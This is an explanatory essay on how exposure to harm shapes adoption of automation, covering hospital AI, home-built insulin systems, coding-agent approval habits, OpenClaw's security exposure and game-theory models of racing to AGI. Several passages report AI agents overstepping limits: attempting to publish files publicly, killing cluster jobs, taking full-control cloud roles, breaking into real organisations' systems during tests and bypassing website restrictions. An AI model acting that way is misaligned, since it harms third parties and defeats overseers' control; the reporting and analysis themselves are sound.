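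Documentation accounts for much of the growth. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. A mistake in those notes could lead to the wrong treatment, but a doctor can read and correct them first. Fewer hospitals used AI for tasks closer to a diagnosis or treatment decision, such as helping to interpret medical images (55%) or recommending treatments (41%). An exception is predicting which inpatients might deteriorate (70%), but hospitals have had tools for that for many years.

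Richwine and colleagues suggest that documentation spread so widely partly because hospitals saw it as lower-risk. If so, hospitals were somewhat careful about harm that would mostly fall on patients, much as physicians in surveys choose safer treatments for patients than for themselves. Convenience also mattered. Hospitals that used records software from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than otherwise similar hospitals with other suppliers.

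In the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues also asked hospitals already using predictive AI whether they had tested most of their models for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after installation. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% were already using generative AI and another 40% planned to start within a year. Among those that did just one, 61% were already using it. The more thorough hospitals seem to have been willing to wait, but only briefly. About a third of the hospitals did none of the three for most of their models, and 28% of these were using generative AI.

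A hospital counts as a user in these surveys even if only a few of its doctors use the tool, so the 77% figure is a poor measure of how much of their work hospitals have automated. Loop users, by contrast, had the automation adjusting their insulin at least 83% of the time.

### How much of the difference is exposure?

Patients adopted medical automation more slowly than hospitals in raw numbers, but lack of access explains why so few built their own insulin systems better than fear does. Perhaps 10,000 people used home-built systems over ten years, while generative AI reached most American hospitals within about three years of ChatGPT's release. A hospital can buy AI from the company that already supplies its records, whereas a patient who wanted Loop, a home-built system, had to find a compatible pump and build the app. Once companies sold finished systems that doctors could prescribe,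 automated insulin delivery became standard treatment.

Patients were also already in danger. In the three months before starting Loop, 18% of its users had at least one severe episode of low blood sugar, as did a quarter of the children under seven. Patients had to compare the risk of the automation with the risk of going without it. If Loop prevented even a few more episodes than it caused, their full exposure to the harm was a reason to adopt it sooner. A patient with a hernia can usually have a safe, familiar operation, so they have much less to gain from an unproven robot.

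Continuous readings made it less risky to try the system early, because users could see within hours whether it was keeping their glucose steady and switch it off if it wasn't. A surgical patient can't go back to the old method halfway through an operation. But the user and the algorithm rely on the same sensor. If it reads 300 when the true level is 120, the algorithm uses the wrong number and the user can't detect the error by watching the screen. A finger-prick test would reveal it, but calibrating the sensor with finger-pricks was one of the chores that led people to stop using the 670G.

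Regulation, procurement and liability should all slow hospitals down, so the adoption figures may understate how quickly hospitals would adopt automation without them. Liability also exposes hospitals to part of the patient's loss, so the comparison is between patients, who bore nearly all of the harm, and hospitals, which bore some of it.

Insulin users provide a better test, because an overdose could kill any of them. A third of Lal and colleagues' patients gave up the 670G's Auto Mode within a year, while 3% to 14% of Loop users stopped within six months. The range is wide because 62 people stopped sending data without explaining why. Loop users had sought the system out and were unusually capable, and the 670G took a lot of work to use. Those differences explain the gap much better than exposure to harm, which both groups faced.

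People also did not wait longer when the risk was to themselves than when it was to their children. Of the 558 new Loop users, 236 (42%) were under 14, although most people with type 1 diabetes are adults. A parent had presumably made or approved the decision for these children. Parents may have been especially keen to have their child's glucose monitored overnight.

Personal exposure may have led people to test the technology somewhat more carefully. Lewis developed her system on her own body, and the Loop community spent months testing the Omnipod connection before anyone else could use it. By contrast, a third of hospitals with predictive AI skipped all three basic checks on most of their models. But these pioneers were unusual, and the thousands who followed mostly relied on their testing.

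## How much freedom do users give AI agents that can harm them?

Someone who lets software control their insulin can't approve each dose, but most AI agents let users choose how closely to supervise them. A user can make the agent ask before every action, let it work alone, or choose something in between. Some companies that make agents record these choices.

The best records cover coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. One bad command can delete files, wipe a database or leak passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such damage may never appear in the finished code, so a developer who checks only the code can miss it.

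Many agents use approval prompts. The agent shows the user the command it would run or the file it would open, then waits for a yes or no. The user can often tell it to stop asking about that kind of action, or turn off the prompts altogether.

### What an agent can break, and who pays for it

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near misses inside the company, all stopped by an automated check. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

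Anthropic would have borne most of those losses, and the employee using the agent much less. That is probably typical when employees use agents at work. If an agent wipes a company's main database, the employee who approved the command might lose their job at worst, while the employer loses revenue and its customers lose their data. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. About half worked with sensitive data, 38% on live production systems, and 32% on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

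People who connect an agent to their own accounts bear a larger share of the harm it can cause. When Summer Yue's agent deleted emails from her inbox, she was the main victim. But her inbox also contains other people's messages, and an agent with web access can harm strangers.

Users also don't make all the choices. An employer may pick the agent, and the agent's maker sets its default behavior. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. New sessions on its individual and team plans now default to "auto mode," in which a separate AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Other products offer less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of them. With five, users couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

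### How fast agents spread at work

In April 2026, the programming website Stack Overflow asked 1,100 developers and other professionals whether they used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* compares their answers with those from its 2025 survey:

| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
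| No, but planning to | 17% | 4% |
| No, but using other AI tools | 37% | 16% |
| No AI tools at all | 14% | 21% |

Total use rose from 31% to 59%, and most of the growth was in daily use. That rise of 28 percentage points exceeds the 17% who had been planning to start, so if the two surveys reached similar people, many of the new users had no such plans a year earlier. But the surveys may have reached different groups. The share using no AI tools also rose by half, which would be strange in a single group rapidly adopting agents.

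In 2026, 44% of respondents still strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% in 2025. Use of agents nearly doubled over the same period.

Daily use was highest in financial technology, at 55%, compared with 31% in banking and other financial services. Firms in both industries handle other people's money, so who bears the harm doesn't easily explain the gap, but banks' stricter rules and older computer systems might. Healthcare (36%) and government (35%) were close to the overall average, and energy was lowest at 17%. But the 1,100 people were spread over at least 13 industries, an average of fewer than 85 in each, so a ten-point difference could easily be chance.

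The surveys show who uses agents but not what the agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its models. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic's classifier labelled only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

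So agents spread first in a field where people can undo many mistakes. Programmers keep old versions of their code and can usually restore them. That gives them little reason to wait, so their fast adoption isn't in itself a sign of recklessness. Still, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic also had Claude classify the actions, and Claude could see only part of each customer's system.

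The work is also becoming riskier. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent deploying, configuring and running software, where a mistake can affect a live system, grew from 14% to 21%.

### What users say they allow

People describe themselves as fairly strict with agents. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read approval prompts carefully. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one administrator rights over their computer.

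Users appear to give Claude Code much more freedom, based on Anthropic's usage records. They approve 97% of approval prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with those prompts turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned the prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

These figures are more compatible than they seem. If 63% of people rarely or never let agents run alone, the other 37% do so at least sometimes, and they could easily account for a quarter of all sessions. The 97% approval rate is also consistent with careful review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of commands.

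However, that 97% excludes actions that users had already told Claude Code not to ask about. The remaining prompts should be less routine, and the people who still see them are probably more careful than those who turned them off. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic measured both rates the same way, the refusal rate has fallen by more than half, though this may be partly because the agent proposes fewer bad commands.

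Developers' own accounts are better evidence that many don't review agents' actions closely. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said this, and for using the internet or outside services, 36% did. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be higher. The sample isn't representative, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable submissions.

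Developers who reviewed their agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more independence also didn't make up for it with more safeguards.

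Skipping an agent's permission prompts can be reasonable. Someone who gets 100 a day and spends ten seconds on each loses about 17 minutes a day, or roughly $4,000 a year at $60 an hour. A freelancer who would avoid only one $1,000 mistake a year by reading them all is better off skipping them. Reading them makes sense if it would prevent a $100,000 loss once every ten years, which averages $10,000 a year. But an employee who would bear little of that loss has little selfish reason to read them.

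In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than with their own projects. The rest may be equally careful in both places, or more careful at home. People who were mainly protecting themselves should be more careful with their own projects. But the extra care at work isn't pure concern for others, because work systems are often more valuable and employees have to answer to a boss. The finding resembles the medical surveys in which physicians took fewer risks with patients than with themselves.

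Developers of safety-critical systems are an exception to that pattern. They approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, according to Wu and colleagues, although failures of their systems could injure other people. These developers may use agents more, or rely on later tests to catch problems.

### One dangerous command

For the announcement of auto mode, Anthropic measured how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

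Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused an obviously dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's real users refuse 3% of all prompts, so the tired testers refused the dangerous command only slightly more often than real users refuse prompts in general.

But the testers had nothing to lose, since they were paid to work on computers and projects that weren't theirs. The experiment is good evidence that attention fades over a long session, as it did in the earlier laboratory studies of complacency, but it doesn't test the effect of personal exposure. That would have needed a second group with something at stake, such as a bonus they'd lose by approving the command.

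People did much better in another experiment where they also had nothing at stake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went further than they should have. Participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of those seven. The frequency of the bad actions probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result. People who see an agent overstep several times in a short session have a reason to keep reading, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Real use is probably closer to Anthropic's test.

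Anthropic also has some evidence about people who had something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Exposed users sometimes approve actions that hurt them or their employers. The figures don't include how many other harmful actions they refused, so we can't compare them with the testers. Users also chose their own mode, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed.

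The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

If these results hold up in ordinary use, users who let the automated check approve commands are safer than those who click through one prompt after another, so approving every step isn't necessarily a sign of caution. This doesn't apply to sessions that start with approvals turned off, where neither the user nor the check reviews each command. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was defending a new default that lets its product work longer without interruption. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

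### What experienced users watch for

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users may have become complacent, or they may have learned that the agent rarely does anything harmful.

The same study found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach is reasonable if mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't help with an irreversible command that has already run. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product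 enough to keep using it, so the same person's habits may have changed less than these averages suggest.

Users seem to have interrupted mostly to protect the quality of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or correct something (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage wasn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

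People are also much stricter about plans than about individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual actions. They are clearly reading the plans, but not every rejection reflects worry about harm, because rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a better one.

The 400,000 sessions show the same division. According to the classifier, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run. The agent typically took around ten actions per instruction.

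Users may keep control of the plan because bad plans waste their time almost every day, while an agent may never run a ruinous command. The Munich taxi drivers also seem to have responded more to repair bills than to the risk of injury. If this explains users' behavior, exposure does make people careful with agents, but mainly about frequent, minor losses. Much of the danger comes from the commands, which users have largely left to the agents.

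Some of the relaxation is justified. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times people at Anthropic stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people also seem to supervise hard tasks less than easy ones, which is more worrying. Among agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

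### OpenClaw spread despite the warnings

Agents used at work often put an employer's property at risk. OpenClaw, the free personal agent that Yue used, is a better test of personal exposure because people install it themselves and connect it to their own messages, files and accounts. It first appeared in November 2025 under a different name and quickly became popular in late January 2026.

OpenClaw's installation screen showed users stark warnings about the risk. The security company Bitsight reproduces them in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* and believes that most users just wanted the latest tool. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco called OpenClaw an "absolute nightmare" and the research firm Gartner warned that attackers who broke into a computer running it could get the keys to its user's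 other services. It also reports that Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud had launched one-click installation.

OpenClaw's documentation describes it as software to run locally or behind a secure connection. Yet SecurityBrief Asia, citing scans by the security company Censys, reports that the number of copies reachable from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* dates the higher count to 31 January 2026. *ASTELD* (2026) gives a reported total of about 500,000 by August, of which more than 30,000 had serious security problems. These counts may use different methods, so they show the growth only roughly.

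Researchers found the faults quickly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's developers published between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day, and traced the repair for 472 of them. Discovery and repair were far faster than drivers or pilots ever had, though a repair protects only the people who install it. The process still began too late for the strong form of the exposure claim, because more than 21,000 copies were already open to the internet on 31 January.

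Some Cisco employees used OpenClaw even though the company's researchers had given one of the harshest warnings about it. A post on Cisco's news blog describes how its author and 40 colleagues ended up discussing their personal use of OpenClaw with the company's head of operations. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 17% to 19% of those asked about tools for building agents had used OpenClaw (the survey's text and chart give different figures), and many more wanted to.

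This doesn't prove that users ignored the danger. Some may have run OpenClaw on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it, much as Yue started with a test inbox. Others may not have understood the warning. Nobody counted the people who read it and decided not to continue, and the exposure argument relies on their caution. But enough people were clearly bold or uninformed for use to grow very fast.

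Institutions imposed the firmest restrictions. In March 2026, China's national cybersecurity response centre issued two warnings in two days, and state-owned banks and government agencies then barred OpenClaw from office computers, according to infosecge's blog post *China Restricted OpenClaw at Banks and Government Agencies*. For state bodies, a government warning is close to an order, so the bans look more like regulation than self-protection.

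OpenClaw's developers seem to have put convenience first. Version 2.0, released in August, made the agent easier to install. It also added a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

### After agents cause harm

Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make users stricter. Wu and colleagues found that 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The odds of doing so were still nearly three times as high for those who knew of one after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users probably both hear about more incidents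 and approve more freely. The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show how people behaved before they heard of an incident, or whether hearing of one made them less careful.

The companies that make agents have reacted more strongly, mostly after harm to outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack a practice target, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing.

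The three organisations had no part in the decision to run those tests. Anthropic itself mainly risked lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and it did slow down. It paused some training and cybersecurity tests, including outside tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

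In October, Anthropic reported further incidents that did not involve its users' own property. Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on public data and exploited basic software flaws on websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than the earlier ones. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that some had happened in internal use as well as in tests, and that the company ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

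A company can therefore restrict its agents sharply when other people get hurt and it is blamed. The outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic to discover the incidents and tell them. IANS reports that the White House also responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems. Any precautions the companies take from now on won't reliably show what they would do without government pressure.

Less than two weeks later, on 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team customers. This may well be consistent with its restrictions on testing, since the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But customers who never open the settings will hand over approval without having decided to, so the number using auto mode will be a poor measure of their caution.

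## What changes when rivals and bystanders share the harm?

The threshold rule for a single adopter assumes that waiting keeps the adopter safe. For example, a driver who never switches on Autopilot can't die because their own Autopilot failed. But a company that holds back a dangerous AI system is still exposed if a rival releases a similar one and the harm reaches everyone. An adopter in that position may have good reason to hurry, even if they would lose everything in a disaster.

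### Why a bigger catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all human mental work. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the rival who came second gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*, no matter who caused it. The expected payoffs are:

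Going first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

and the size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in that condition at all.

Suppose the system is 90% likely to be safe, costs $100 billion to deploy, and would be worth $500 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser. One player's expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, are then:

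| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Going first | Coming second | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | −650 | −1,000 | 0 |
| $20 trillion | −1,650 | −2,000 | 0 |

A developer with no rivals should not deploy this system. A developer who is sure that the rival will deploy should go first, because that is $350 billion better than coming second. Doubling the catastrophe doesn't change that difference, because each side bears half of the total harm whoever goes first. The single-adopter rule would still count that half against deploying, but it doesn't affect the decision in this race.

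Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example with the $10 trillion catastrophe, it runs from $111 billion, where going first starts to beat coming second, to $1,222 billion, where deploying would pay on average even after counting the catastrophe. With the $20 trillion catastrophe, the bottom of the range stays where it was and the top rises to $2,333 billion. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the range does widen.)

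Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Suppose two developers each believe that their own system is 90% likely to be safe and the other's only 85%. At most one of them can be right, but to each, going first seems to cut the chance of losing $10 trillion from 15% to 10%, which is worth $500 billion. That's more than the cost of deployment, so each would want to go first even if the system earned nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI could be in the greatest hurry to build it.

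### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy at the same risk. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, which leaves out the last column of the table. If a developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the rival will deploy, it should wait, because waiting has an expected cost of $500 billion and going first costs $650 billion. It should go first only if it is more than 65% sure that the rival will otherwise deploy. If the catastrophe costs $20 trillion, that threshold rises to 82.5%. A bigger catastrophe therefore does deter a developer that has real doubt about whether its rival will deploy.

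Tan's result also requires the harm to fall equally on both sides. If an AI agent wipes its owner's database, the owner's competitors lose nothing, so the expected damage counts fully against using the agent. It therefore applies to disasters that spread well beyond whoever caused them, and much less to the everyday accidents that users of coding agents risk.

A penalty that only the deployer pays restores the deterrent. Tan suggests making developers set aside money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. For the developer to be as careful as a planner who counts both sides' losses, the penalty has to be twice *D*, or $20 trillion in the first example. In Tan's formula, the developer pays only if the system fails. If developers always lost the money for deploying without a certificate, as Tan proposes, $2 trillion would be enough. That is still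 more than a developer could plausibly set aside, and Tan accepts that the full penalty is impossible in practice, though a smaller one would help. The calculation also counts only the two rivals' losses, and including bystanders' losses would raise the penalty further.

Sharing the prize, instead of the harm, can also discourage early deployment. If the loser were guaranteed about 48% of the winnings in the example, neither side would deploy before a planner would want. With an even split, coming second is always better than winning, because only the winner pays for deployment. But someone would have to enforce the split on a winner who, by assumption, has just become far more powerful than everyone else.

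Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race. It could teach developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they expected, but that wouldn't affect their choice between first and second place. It could also make the system look less likely to work safely, which would affect that choice. But if developers' estimate of its safety fell from 90% to 50%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise only from $111 billion to $200 billion.

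### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough shared danger can keep rivals from racing. Their two countries each choose between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. When both are holding back, neither wants to break away as long as

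*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a slow country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one. Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which adds 24 to its expected payoff before the shared cost is subtracted. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If the shared cost is 40, mutual restraint is stable, and each country can expect 60 instead of the 20 it would get if both accelerated.

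However, the race is stable too. Once the other country has accelerated, a country that slows down gives up 24 and avoids no harm, because both will suffer it anyway. As in Tan's model, the danger then doesn't affect the choice. Abraham and her colleagues ask whether two countries that are holding back would continue to do so, while Tan starts with a race already under way. In both models, a fully exposed player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason.

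Trust is harder to maintain if the two countries disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same costs. If one puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 40, the first will accelerate, and the second should then follow even though it thinks the race is a mistake.

In a repeated version of the model, countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that cheats can expect many rounds of retaliation. That threat weakens as AGI gets closer. Retaliation also works only if countries can detect cheating, so in the model they have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

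### Cutting safety to keep up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model of teams racing to build AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would work instead of causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

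A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so nobody can gain by causing one. What pushes teams to take risks is how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity, or *e*. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With *µ* set to 1:

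| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% |

Exposure to the harm makes two teams perfectly careful if each considers losing to its rival half as bad as a disaster. Adding three more teams raises the risk of disaster to 60%, even though each team has as much to lose as before.

Knowing more about a rival can increase the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team close behind has a reason to cut safety and the leader has to respond. Inspections that reveal a rival's progress help to enforce an agreement to go slowly, but without an agreement they can make the race more dangerous. Tan similarly expects a developer to rush out an unsafe system when it learns that its rival is about to deploy.

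### The least cautious actor sets the date

Even actors who don't compete can have this problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge independently whether some action would be harmful. If any one of them can go ahead alone, one bad judgement is enough for it to happen. When each of *N* actors has a chance *p* of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 20 actors with a 5% chance each, that is 64%.

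The same thing happens with timing. Suppose 20 developers would each wait between zero and ten years, with every length of wait equally likely. The average wait would be five years, but the first deployment would come, on average, after less than six months. If greater exposure doubled every developer's wait, the average wait would rise by five years, but the first deployment would come only about six months later.

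The 64% figure assumes the actors make mistakes independently. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will often be wrong together, which brings the chance that at least one deploys closer to 5%. But once one deploys, the others may feel they have to follow. How far the harm spreads also matters. A reckless OpenClaw user mostly endangers their own files, but a developer whose system could cause a global disaster could recklessly make the decision for everyone.

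Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking the rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits earlier but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

People can also agree not to act alone. In 1974, American microbiologists voluntarily stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted less than a year, ending when they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

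Critics doubt that lone actors are usually a problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Their counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. This is a good objection to telling everyone to conform, but the boldest actor still moves first, whether or not the results are good.

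### What exposed developers did in 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic evidently think AI could kill them too. In 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They kept building AI, and in 2026 they and many of their employees began asking for ways to slow down together.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", which is the situation in the models. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Summer Yue, whose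 agent had gone through her inbox earlier in the year.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes an early count of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages use LinkedIn's staff numbers, which include many people who don't work on AI models, and they probably understate support among senior researchers. Signing required little sacrifice, since the signatories could keep their jobs and shares while the race continued. A signature therefore shows stated caution, meaning what people say they would risk.

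Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and later set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced AI. He rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

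Tan cites Amodei as someone who races because he believes his company is safer than its rivals. Amodei says this misreads his strategy, which is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to copy. But he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. His argument about authoritarian states also sounds a lot like the saviour premium.

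At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits as a way to keep people in control. A week before the proposal, the company's chief scientist had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Any such agreement would have to include even the most reluctant developer.

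### Caution or a way to stay ahead?

Some critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI helped word the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

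Self-interest and caution are hard to tell apart here because they can lead to the same request. In the two-country example, a selfish player who fears the shared harm would refuse to slow down alone but would gladly accept a limit on both sides, since mutual restraint is worth three times as much to it as a race.

The details of a proposal offer some clues about why a leading company supports it. Audits and risk assessments are easier for a rich company to afford, so requiring them of small developers too could protect the leaders. A cap on capability restricts the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a leader that cared only about staying ahead would have little reason to want one. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of rule. People with no company to protect have also asked for limits. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers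 behind three state AI safety laws told developers that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

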